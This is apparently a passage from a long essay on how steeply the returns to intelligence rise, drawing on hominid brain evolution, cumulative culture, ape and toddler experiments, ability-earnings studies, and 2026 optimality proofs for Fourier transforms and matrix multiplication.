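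Stronger selection for intelligence could have hidden some increase in difficulty. But Yudkowsky points out that selection can't make use of very small improvements. In a population of N, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to every member, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, the chance is 0.2 per cent and the time is about 26,000 generations, or about 650,000 years. If each mutation had added so little, hominid brains would have almost stopped evolving.

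### Other reasons for brains to grow

The model assumes that the burden of brain tissue and the benefits of thinking stayed the same. If energy became easier to obtain, the brain would grow even on a curve with sharply diminishing returns. Halving the burden in the model makes the brain about 41 per cent larger on curve S, with no change in wiring.

Energy seems to have been a serious constraint. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use is proportional to its number of neurons. Doubling the neurons in a human brain would therefore raise the body's energy needs by about 20 per cent, and the brain would then use a third of the total. *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons* (Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel, 2012) argues that primates can't sustain both a very large body and a very large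 number of neurons. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors may have overcome this limit while other apes did not.

Cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available, is one proposed explanation. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016) disputes it. The earlier calculation relied on the feeding habits of ten non-human primates that mostly eat plants, and ignored the extra meat and fat in early human diets. The newer model still finds that a large brain requires many calories per hour of foraging. That could partly support Yudkowsky, because cleverer hominids may have found more food, which would make the extra energy itself one of the returns to intelligence.

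A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, so brains might have stopped growing even if larger ones would have been very useful. Yudkowsky thinks this adequately explains why nobody has a head three times the normal size. But he doubts that humans are right at the limit, since some people have larger heads than average and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today. He concludes that there has been no strong recent selection for larger brains as such, and that the returns to cognition or brain size may have levelled off. Of all his evidence, this is the closest to the human level, and it suggests that marginal returns were lower there than earlier in hominid history.

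The benefits of thinking may also have changed because hominids competed with one another. If people prefer the cleverest mate, being slightly cleverer than rivals can bring many more children, even if it doesn't help solve practical problems. Competition for status or allies could have the same effect. Competition would then keep brains growing without much gain for the species as a whole. Yudkowsky grants that, to the extent this happened, we should expect smaller benefits to carry over to a machine working on a scientific problem.

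Reproductive fitness is also different from power. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, had only one child. The fossil record could show that the fitness returns to intelligence had fallen to zero while the returns to science were still high, or the reverse. In a forum summary of the paper, Yudkowsky himself warns against treating hominid brain growth as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size.

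### Knowledge that outlives its inventors

Many researchers think individual brainpower explains only a small part of what humans can do. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson emphasise cumulative culture, in which people learn skills from others, improve some of them and pass them on. After enough generations, a group has tools and methods that none of its members could have invented alone. Stout and Hecht (2017) describe modern humans as living among artefacts, skills and beliefs that have accumulated this way.

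Henrich points to European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived for many generations. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals but didn't know which plants were safe or how to prepare them. Katja Grace's comparison of a stone-age genius with an ordinary modern person also relies on a difference in knowledge.

The history of human population growth also supports this account. Modern humans appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, with brains of about the present size. For about 97 per cent of the time since, they lived as foragers and probably never numbered more than a few million. The population then grew about 1,600-fold in 10,000 years without any increase in brain size.

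Human genes kept changing after farming began. Yudkowsky cites a claim that the rate of change may have risen a hundredfold, although he thinks that much of it concerned traits such as digesting milk and skin colour. Foragers also had considerable power over other species. Large animals began dying out in great numbers tens of thousands of years before farming, and many researchers attribute much of this loss to human hunters. But the hunters used weapons and techniques they had learned from other people, so the extinctions are not clear evidence of what individual intelligence can do alone.

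### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If culture explains most of the gap, young children who have not yet absorbed much of it should resemble apes in many ways. Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but could not read and had not started school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some tasks tested understanding of the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others tested social skills, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching a demonstration.

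The researchers compared two hypotheses. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task by about the same amount. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, the children should have done better mainly on the social tasks.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks, overall | 68% | 68% | 59% |
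| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Social tasks, overall | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that their results strongly support the hypothesis of special social skills and do not support the general intelligence hypothesis. The overall pattern fits this conclusion, but the tie on physical tasks is fragile. Children did better than chimpanzees on four of the ten physical tasks and worse on three. One of those three was using the stick, which each participant tried only once. Without that task, the children's physical score rises to about 73 per cent, compared with about 67 for the chimpanzees. The social gap was largest on the demonstration task, which had only three trials.

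Herrmann and colleagues also mention the possibility that humans are especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts and aims that cause other people's behaviour. This could explain why children did better both on the causal tasks that required them to judge before acting and on most of the social tasks. It would be closer to a difference in general reasoning.

The apes were also much older than the children, with the chimpanzees averaging 10 years. The study therefore can't show how an adult human without any culture would compare with an adult ape. The scores of 68 and 74 per cent measure skill on particular tasks and can't be converted into an amount of power in the world. But the study gives a plausible reason why one species could accumulate far more knowledge than another without its members being far better at solving physical problems on their own.

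### Dividing the credit

If intelligence and culture multiply each other's effects, there is no single answer to what share of human power comes from each. Suppose an ape's power is 1, human intelligence multiplies power by 4, and human culture multiplies it by 1,000. Humans then have a power of 4,000, a gain of 3,999 over apes.

If we add human intelligence first, power rises from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. If we add culture first, power rises to 1,000, and intelligence then adds 3,000. Intelligence therefore accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the total gain in one order and 75 per cent in the other. Comparing ratios removes this dependence on order, because intelligence multiplies power by 4 either way. But this works only if each factor could operate without the other, and an ape with human culture may be impossible. Yudkowsky makes this point by imagining chimpanzees that could transfer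 skills directly from brain to brain. He suggests that they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

The two factors also changed together. In Henrich's account, useful knowledge led evolution to favor bigger brains and better learners, who then accumulated more knowledge. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* similarly attributes the brain's growth to several cycles that reinforced one another. This makes it hard to infer causes by studying present-day humans. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a forum post, points out that humans have spent around ten thousand generations adapting to culture. Children's unusual talent for learning from others might therefore be a result of the take-off in human culture rather than its cause. This objection applies directly to the results from toddlers and apes.

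Even so, if stored knowledge multiplies the effect of each mind, as in the multiplying model, the same improvement in intelligence could give someone with today's knowledge far more power than it would have given a forager. But the model gives no reason to expect the next improvement to multiply power by 4 again.

### Crossing a threshold

A small improvement in individual ability could also have produced most of the total by allowing culture to accumulate. Suppose the individuals in each generation discover 1 unit of knowledge from scratch. They also carry forward r units for every unit the previous generation had, counting both what they copy and what they add by building on it. If r is below 1, knowledge settles at 1/(1 − r). If r is above 1, knowledge grows until something else, such as the amount of land, limits it. In the table, that limit is a million units.

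| Carried forward, r | Final amount of knowledge | Generations needed to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33 | never reaches it |
| 0.99 | 100 | never reaches it |
| 1.01 | 1,000,000 | about 930 |
| 1.02 | 1,000,000 | about 500 |

Raising r from 0.97 to 0.99 adds 67 units to the final amount, while raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 multiplies that amount by 10,000. Raising r again to 1.02 leaves the final amount unchanged. Someone who compared two species on either side of the threshold at r = 1 might think that small differences in ability always have enormous effects, although the final amount hardly depends on ability anywhere else.

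After 500 generations, though, the group at 1.02 has reached the limit, while the group at 1.01 has only about 14,000 units. If humans are still far from the limit, being better at accumulating knowledge could be a large advantage for a long time, even if everyone eventually reaches it.

Some evidence supports a threshold of this kind. Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately people copy skills. If each copy has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a skill lasts about ten copies on average. At 95 per cent it lasts about twenty, so a small gain in accuracy doubles its lifetime. A commenter on Ngo's post replies that some skills are easier to copy than others, so each skill might have its own threshold while the number of skills a species can pass on rises smoothly.

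A threshold would also explain why no other species is close to humans. Yudkowsky takes the lack of close rivals as evidence against strongly diminishing returns. If returns diminished strongly, he argues, chimpanzees should have nearly caught up, just as many species have evolved comparable poisons. But if only one species has crossed a threshold, it can be far ahead of the others even if returns diminish both below and above that threshold.

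Yudkowsky considers the objection that most of the gap between humans and other species came from large numbers of people sharing knowledge, so we have no reason to expect a similar gain from better brains. He replies that humans may be only slightly past the threshold for sharing knowledge. They can't copy a skill directly into another mind or duplicate their best scientists, but machines might be able to. He grants that going from no sharing to 1 per cent could matter more than going from 1 per cent to 99, but points to the printing press, which came long after speech and writing and seems to have led to larger gains than either. Several other things were changing at the time, so the example is suggestive at best.

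Yudkowsky also finds it unlikely that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet observed the remaining thresholds. The ape comparison provides at most one example of a threshold, and we can't infer from one example how far away the next one is. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* adds that AI training may lack this threshold, because most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, while training doesn't start again from scratch after each small change to the system.

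### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objects to extrapolating from apes at all. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), in a passage that Ngo quotes, he argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for reproductive success as chimpanzees, not for their ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. Some simple changes may therefore have been available that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology without helping them reproduce. Sharing knowledge greatly benefits the group but may do very little for the individual who passes it on.

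A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compares this to a student who spends years on physics and then takes up abstract algebra. The student already knows a lot of mathematics and so progresses quickly. A graph of the student's ability in algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been working on something else until then.

*Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* gives some biological support to the idea that the changes behind the human brain were simple. It attributes the brain's size and structure mainly to fast foetal brain growth continuing into early infancy, after changes in how a few regulatory genes work. If so, the brain could grow a great deal without a new organ having to evolve.

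AI developers, unlike evolution, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise more steadily, without a jump like the one from apes to humans. This doesn't imply that the total returns to intelligence are small. Christiano thinks systems slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, and Ngo notes that Christiano expects much faster change than any mainstream view does.

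In a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky replies that the jump is still evidence about what kinds of mind are possible. Adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape produced a mind that could eventually build nuclear plants, although evolution had not selected for that ability. Small changes in design can therefore produce very general abilities. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95 per cent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of the human effect on the environment. He thinks Christiano has shown only that AI might develop differently, not that it will develop smoothly.

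The existence of humans shows that such changes are possible starting from an ape, but not that they are possible starting from a human, or that developers would miss them until they caused a sudden jump. Ngo gives only a 30 per cent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement, and notes that AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential critique.

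Ngo also proposes a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys, over many generations, for progress towards a technological civilisation. On Christiano's view, the monkeys' abilities would rise much more steadily than those of human ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards expecting a jump anyway, because culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human.

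## Comparing people: ability, earnings and achievement

Comparing humans with apes covers a wide range of intelligence but gives only two points on the returns curve. People differ much less from one another, but armies, schools and tax offices have recorded the test scores and later careers of hundreds of thousands of them. These records can show roughly how steep the curve is around the human level, at least for outcomes such as pay.

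### Test scores and pay

Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched the scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. The men took the test at 18 or 19, and the wages date from ages 35 to 45, according to Fortune (2023). Pay rose strongly with ability overall, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation (15 points on most IQ scales) above the mean. About one person in six scores at least that high. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

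Prestige followed a similar but weaker pattern. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability.

Kording and Marinescu cite the Swedish plateau as evidence of decreasing returns to individual intelligence. But the study sorted men by pay and then averaged their ability. To find the return to ability, we have to sort people by ability and then average their pay, and the two can look very different. Suppose 1,000 people have these jobs:

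| | Very able people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job | 56 | 834 |
| Good job | 40 | 60 |
| Top job | 4 | 6 |

Very able people hold 40 per cent of the good jobs and 40 per cent of the top jobs, so average ability levels off between the two. Yet a very able person is six times as likely as anyone else to have a top job.

The Swedish plateau suggests that something other than ability determines who moves from a good salary to an enormous one. The researchers think luck and social background probably matter a great deal (University of Amsterdam, 2023). If luck sometimes multiplies a person's pay tenfold, whatever their ability, the highest earners will mostly be lucky people. Average ability could then level off among them even if each extra point of ability raised everyone's expected pay by the same amount.

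Finland has very similar records but no plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, used the test scores of conscripts born between 1962 and 1974 and their earnings at 35 to 45. The strictest sample contained 336,000 men. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish graph looks almost the same as the Swedish one. Within the top tenth, it gets steeper. The average test score was at about the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, about the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for the top 1 per cent of earners.

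Terviö also sorted the men by ability, which gives a more direct estimate of the return. Their average earnings rank rose almost linearly from the 15th to the 90th percentile of test scores, and slightly faster above the 90th.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö's *Steeper at the Top* (2024) extended the comparison to Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country. In both countries, the relation between ability and earnings was steepest near the top. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the top 1 per cent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored only about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1 per cent.

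Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that high earners may turn some of their pay into capital income, which wage records leave out, or that some future high earners in Sweden didn't try hard on the test. The Finnish records also have a flaw: they replace every wage in the top 1 per cent with the median of that group. But this would tend to flatten the curve, so it can't explain why the curve gets steeper. In all three countries, top earners score only about one standard deviation above the middle, but the slope just below them differs between countries.

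### Looking for a threshold

In 2021 the psychologists Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris found no threshold beyond which intelligence stops helping, although many people believe there is one at an IQ of about 120. They also found no disadvantage to high ability. They used studies that had followed four representative groups, a total of 48,558 people, in the United States and Britain from 1957 onwards. Most outcomes in work, education, health and social life either improved steadily with ability measured in youth or had almost no relation to it. Ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 per cent of the variation, depending on the outcome. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line explained only about another 0.1 per cent.

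Some psychologists have proposed a similar threshold for creativity. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for it. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and their estimates of it differed.

A representative group of 48,558 people includes only about 500 from the top 1 per cent. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth concentrates on people in that top 1 per cent. It recruited American children who did very well by age 13 on the SAT, a college entrance test for 17- and 18-year-olds. If they had taken it at the usual age, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum, which would have hidden the differences between them.

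*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) divides more than 2,300 of these children, all in the top 1 per cent, into four groups by score. More than 25 years later, people in the highest group were considerably more likely than those in the lowest to have a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent, or an income in the top 5 per cent. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) studied 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1 per cent and found that early scores also predicted tenure at a leading American university.

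*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested whether high scorers succeed only because they get into better courses, by comparing people with the same level of degree. Among 1,586 people in the top 1 per cent of ability, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Higher scorers may also have been more motivated, so this doesn't prove that ability caused the whole difference.

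Even exceptional ability does not guarantee a doctorate or a patent. Lubinski and Benbow describe two groups of people from the top 1 in 10,000 in maths or verbal ability. In one group, 44 per cent earned a doctorate and 15 per cent a patent. In the other, 37 per cent earned a doctorate and 9 per cent a patent. These rates are many times those in the general population, where under 2 per cent earn a doctorate and about 1 per cent a patent, but most members of both groups never patented anything.

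The psychologist Lewis Terman began the best-known study of gifted children in the 1920s, choosing children with IQs above about 140. They did reasonably well on the whole, but many were not especially successful, and Terman concluded that "intellect and achievement are far from perfectly correlated". Two children who were tested and rejected for the study later won Nobel prizes. Kording and Marinescu present both facts as evidence of decreasing returns.

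Neither fact shows this. A correlation measures how closely achievement follows ability, not how much each extra point of ability adds. If every point added £1,000 to a person's income but luck added or removed up to £100,000, the correlation would be weak even though the return never diminished.

We should also expect to see rejected prizewinners if very high ability helps a great deal. Suppose that people in the top 1 per cent of ability are 20 times as likely as others to win a Nobel prize. People outside the top 1 per cent would still win about 83 per cent of the prizes, because there are 99 times as many of them.

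Terman's results could even overstate the effect of ability. According to *A Century of Findings on Intellectual Precocity* (2023), the children came from homes about one standard deviation above the norm in socioeconomic status, so some of their success may be due to money and connections.

### How much depends on the outcome

| People | Outcome | Pattern at high ability or high pay |
|---|---|---|
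| Swedish conscripts | Wages | Average ability levels off among high earners |
| Finnish and Norwegian conscripts | Earnings | The relation gets steeper |
| American and British cohorts | Many life outcomes | Roughly a straight line, or no relation |
| Americans in the top 1 per cent | Doctorates, patents, publications, income | Higher scores still bring more success |
| Terman's children | Eminence | Most do not become eminent |

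The choice of outcome can't explain the difference between Sweden and its neighbours, because all these studies measured pay and used similar tests. It explains more of the contrast between the Swedish result and the American work on patents, since getting a patent requires solving a technical problem, whereas a very high salary may also depend on contacts, industry and timing. But the American study also found that people with higher ability were more likely to have a high income. This finding and the Swedish plateau could both be right, because the American study measured the chance of a high income at each level of ability, while the Swedish one measured average ability at each level of income.

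The pattern can vary even within personal finance. According to *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, people of average ability have the most debt. Savings rise increasingly fast with ability, although this effect is no longer significant after allowing for income. A straight line best fits the relationship between ability and financial stress.

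### A narrow range, measured in ranks

All these studies estimate a slope over the small range of ability found among people. This makes it easy to mistake a large effect for a small one, a problem statisticians call range restriction. Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.5 with some achievement in the whole population, and each extra point brings the same gain at every level. Within the top 1 per cent, the correlation would be only about 0.18, because ability varies less than a third as much there while luck and other traits vary as much as before.

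Humanity as a whole may be a similarly narrow sample of possible minds. If so, weak correlations among people would be compatible with either large or small effects from a much bigger difference in ability.

The tests also can't distinguish among the highest scorers. The Swedish score has only nine levels, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, according to *The Long-Term Cognitive and Socioeconomic Consequences of Birth Intervals*. About 4 per cent of men should get the top score on such a scale, so the best of 25 men and the best of 10,000 both get a 9. The Swedish plateau is therefore weak evidence about exceptional ability. The scale can't explain the difference between the two countries, though, because Finland also used nine levels.

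Most scores show where a person stands relative to others, not how much ability they have. The Finnish army kept the same score categories for years while recruits' results improved, then apparently changed the scale. The average score fell from 5.87 to 5.17 between consecutive test years, even though recruits were answering more questions correctly. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* explains that Norway also changed its scoring to allow for rising results.

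An IQ of 130 therefore means a score two standard deviations above the average, which about one person in 44 reaches. It doesn't mean 30 per cent more intelligence than an IQ of 100. On a scale defined purely by rank, the cleverest of 8 billion people would have an IQ of about 195, however far ahead of everyone else they were. A machine that outperformed all of them would have no place on the scale.

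Measuring ability in ranks rather than other units can also change the shape of the curve. On a bell curve, going from the 98th to the 99th percentile takes about 11 times as many IQ points as going from the 50th to the 51st. A line that gets steeper when plotted against percentiles could therefore be straight when plotted against IQ. Terviö found that the Finnish curve gets steeper near the top on both kinds of scale, so that result doesn't depend on this choice. But a standard deviation only measures how much people differ, and it has no known relation to the distance between a person and a more intelligent machine.

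### Benefits that go to other people

Pay is a private return, meaning what a person gets for themselves. The social return also includes the benefits to everyone else, and the two can be very different. Suppose a village has 100 people, ten of whom are inventors. Each inventor makes an improvement worth £100 a year to every villager and charges nothing for it. Every villager is £1,000 a year better off, and the village gains £100,000 a year. But the inventors are no richer than their neighbours, so a study comparing villagers' ability with their incomes would find no return to ability.

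Some discoveries have had enormous social returns. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites a list that credits about 100 scientists with saving more than 5.5 billion lives, an average of 55 million each, through discoveries such as penicillin, the measles vaccine and the chlorination of water. This overstates their contribution, because other people had to produce and deliver the treatments, and someone else might have made the same discovery a few years later. But even a small fraction of 55 million lives is worth far more than any scientist's salary.

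The social return could also rise more steeply than pay near the top. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7 per cent of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. If inventors keep only a small part of the value they create, their earnings leave out much of this difference.

Pay can also exceed what a person contributes. Böhm, in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, studied the steep rise in pay in Swedish finance and found no evidence that the workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top. Böhm attributes the rise to rents, which are payments above what workers with the same skills could earn elsewhere. So we can't estimate the effect of ability on society by simply scaling up its effect on pay.

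Comparing people in the same society also misses part of the total return to intelligence, because they share technology. A brilliant person and an average one can buy the same phone and take the same antibiotics. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone twice as clever as everyone else doesn't get technology that is twice as good. They can only buy a larger share of what society already produces. The comparison therefore leaves out what earlier thinkers contributed to both people's lives. Because culture accumulates, that contribution may be far larger than any difference between the two.

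### Would the cleverest people rule?

Grace argues that the cleverest people mostly don't run the world, though we might expect them to if intelligence gave people great power. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives seem to be cleverer than average, but not dramatically so. Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test, has little influence on world events.

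This argument is most persuasive for long contests. If intelligence were the main thing that mattered in elections and business rivalries, even a slight advantage in it would often win, because small differences in ability can decide a contest. Clever people could then use their first successes to gain money and allies, which would help them win again. Millions of very able people have had whole careers to do this. Yet most people in the highest positions are not exceptionally intelligent, and many exceptionally intelligent people have ordinary careers.

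Geniuses are absent from government partly because there are so few of them. If one person in 10,000 is exceptionally clever and each of them is 20 times as likely as anyone else to reach high office, they will still hold only about 0.2 per cent of high offices. Their absence is therefore compatible with a large relative advantage. But a large relative advantage may not amount to much power. If an ordinary person has a one-in-a-million chance of leading a country, a 20-fold increase raises it to only one in 50,000.

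Another reply is that people are all very similar in intelligence, so we can learn little from comparing them about what a much larger difference would do. Similarly, people who sleep seven and a half hours may do about as well at work as people who sleep eight, but we can't infer from this how well they would do with no sleep.

Grace doubts that people are so similar, and uses chess as an example. In the Elo system, which predicts results from players' ratings, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart. With a gap that large, the weaker player would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Grace roughly estimates that amateur play is 400 to 2,800 points above random moves, so the range among humans might be as large as the range below them. Chess programs also took about four decades to go from amateur level to beating the world champion.

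The chess example shows that people can differ enormously in performance, but not that they differ as much in intelligence. Ratings also reflect years of practice, and two equally intelligent people can be far apart if only one has studied the game. So the reply still weakens the evidence against large returns, but it gives no reason to expect that a much more intelligent mind would have much more power.

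Other advantages do often outweigh the differences in ability found among people. Someone of average ability who inherits $1 million and earns 4 per cent a year on it receives $40,000 a year, more than twice the top of Grace's range for an extra 30 IQ points. The Finnish records also show how much ability overlaps between high and low earners. A quarter of men at the 10th percentile of earnings had higher test scores than the typical man at the 80th.

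## Scored tasks: how far performance is from the best possible

Pay and prizes show roughly how steep the returns curve is near the human level, but not how high it goes. For a few tasks, mathematicians have proved what the best possible performance is, so we can calculate the room for improvement instead of guessing it from the slope.

Intelligence has no natural unit on these tasks either. But we can measure how much each advance, such as a better method or a doubling of computing power, raises the score, and how much further the score could still rise.

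### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform computes how strong each frequency is in a signal, such as a second of recorded sound. MRI scanners, mobile phones and audio software use it. For a signal of n measurements, the direct method goes through all n of them for each of n frequencies, which takes about n² steps.

In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a much quicker method, the fast Fourier transform. It separates the odd-numbered measurements from the even-numbered ones, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. Transforming two halves directly takes 2 × (n/2)² = n²/2 steps, so a single split almost halves the work on a long signal. The method keeps splitting until only single measurements remain. This takes log n rounds of about n steps each, where log n is the number of times n must be halved to reach 1. For 8 measurements, the direct method takes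 64 steps and the fast method about 24.

For six decades nobody knew whether the factor of log n was necessary. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that it isn't. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the proof applies to linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two earlier values by any constants and adds the results. In this model, the smallest possible number of steps is about n√(log n).

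The table compares the methods for about a million measurements (n = 2²⁰, so log n is 20). It leaves out constant factors, so 5n steps and n steps count as the same.

| Method | Steps | Steps when n = 2²⁰ | Saving over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | n² | 1.1 trillion | |
| Fast Fourier transform (1965) | n log n | 21 million | 52,000 times |
| Optimum (2026) | n√(log n) | 4.7 million | 4.5 times |

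The total return to better methods is a factor of about 234,000 over the direct method, but only 4.5 over the fast Fourier transform. The proof rules out another advance of this kind, though later methods could reduce the constant or remove the new method's tiny extra power of log n.

The remaining room for improvement grew with signal length, but very slowly. It would reach a factor of 10 only at n = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ measurements.

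The new method starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that only adds and subtracts. The usual way to compute it has log n stages. The new method processes many signals together and uses a polynomial to predict nearly all the results. The polynomial's complexity grows only with the square root of the number of stages. The method then corrects the few wrong results, whose positions are known in advance.

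The minimum number of steps depends on how large the constants in the circuit can be. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that about n log n steps are necessary if no constant is larger than 1. Under that rule, the fast Fourier transform was already optimal up to a constant factor. Allowing larger constants made further improvement possible, and the 2026 method achieved all of it.

### When progress seems to be running out

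The saving of 4.5 came after weeks of very small savings. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, describes OpenAI's first improvement, which reduced the power of log n from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³. By early November, others had raised the saving in the exponent to about 0.003. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, then raised it by about 6 billionths.

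| Date (2026) | Saving in the exponent of log n | Share of steps saved when n = 2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | 10⁻¹³ | 3 parts in 10 trillion |
| Early November | 0.00302 | 0.9% |
| 24 November | 0.5 | 78% |

Yao and Liu also calculated that the construction they were refining could save at most about 0.003020166, and their result was within a billionth of that limit. But the limit applied only to that construction, and a few weeks later a different method saved 78 per cent. Anyone who had judged the task by the shrinking gains would have wrongly concluded that the fast Fourier transform was within 1 per cent of the best possible.

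Shrinking gains alone therefore can't show whether performance on a task is near the best possible. They may only mean that people have nearly exhausted one approach. The November proof is much stronger evidence because it covers every possible linear circuit, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Why constants matter

Few of the algorithms AI has recently discovered will make computers faster. In *What AI math is like* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin calls most of them "galactic", computer scientists' term for algorithms that beat others only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

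Suppose a new algorithm takes 10n√(log n) steps and the fast Fourier transform takes n log n. The new algorithm is faster only when √(log n) is above 10, which requires more than 2¹⁰⁰ measurements. For a million measurements, it would take more than twice as long as the fast Fourier transform. Reducing the constant factor can be more useful. In *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*, Alman and Rao cut the leading constant of the fast Fourier transform from 5 to 3.75, which saves about a quarter of the arithmetic on long signals.

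Counting steps also leaves out much of what makes a real program slow. Maier points out that the linear-circuit model does not count the time spent moving data or reading memory, which takes up most of the running time. The transform is also usually one part of a larger job. If it accounts for 10 per cent of a program's running time, making it 4.5 times faster cuts the total running time by less than 8 per cent.

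Whether an advance is large also depends on what we measure. OpenAI's October release included a method for multiplying whole numbers that lowered the power of log n by only 2⁻¹⁸². Ignoring constants, a number would need 2 to the power 2 to the power 2¹⁸² binary digits before this halved the work. Yet David Harvey (2026), who helped find the previous best method, calls the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous" in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. He compares how the savings grow as numbers get longer without limit, and by that standard the new saving is exponentially larger than the celebrated improvements of the previous fifty years.

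### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and much of scientific computing and AI consists of multiplying matrices. The direct method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the product, or n³ in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two matrices, each cut into four blocks, with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this within each block multiplication lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

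Decades of further work brought the exponent down to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof in early October 2026 that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and a proof on 24 November that no method can have a lower exponent. Here are the savings for matrices with 2²⁰ rows, again ignoring constants.

| Exponent | When people or AI reached it | Saving over the row above |
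|---|---|---|
| 3 | Direct method | |
| 2.81 | 1969 | 14 times |
| 2.371 | By 2024 | 420 times |
| 2.25 (optimum) | October 2026 | 5.4 times |

The gains had again become tiny before the jump. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) lists the last two records under the older approach as 2.371339 and 2.371177. For matrices of this size, the difference saves about 0.2 per cent of the steps.

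Pass also gives an explicit version of the new method, whose diminishing returns we can calculate. It starts with a trick that recovers c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications of slightly longer ones. The longer polynomials take more work to multiply, so small values of c bring little or no benefit. With c = 10, repeating the trick gives an exponent of about 2.367, which already beats the old record. With c = 100 it gives about 2.261, and with c = 1,000 about 2.251. Increasing c further brings the exponent closer to 2.25 but never below it.

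Even a proof of the optimal exponent doesn't establish how much improvement is possible for matrices of ordinary size. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes about 1.07 billion multiplications with the direct method and 282 million with Strassen's. OpenAI's lower bound for this size is about 3 million, so the best possible method might need about 90 times fewer multiplications than Strassen's, or only slightly fewer.

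Experts had misjudged several of these ceilings. In two cases, there was more room for improvement than they had thought. According to Harvey, most specialists believed that multiplying n-digit whole numbers takes at least about n log n steps, but AI found a faster method. AI also refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a certain kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve.

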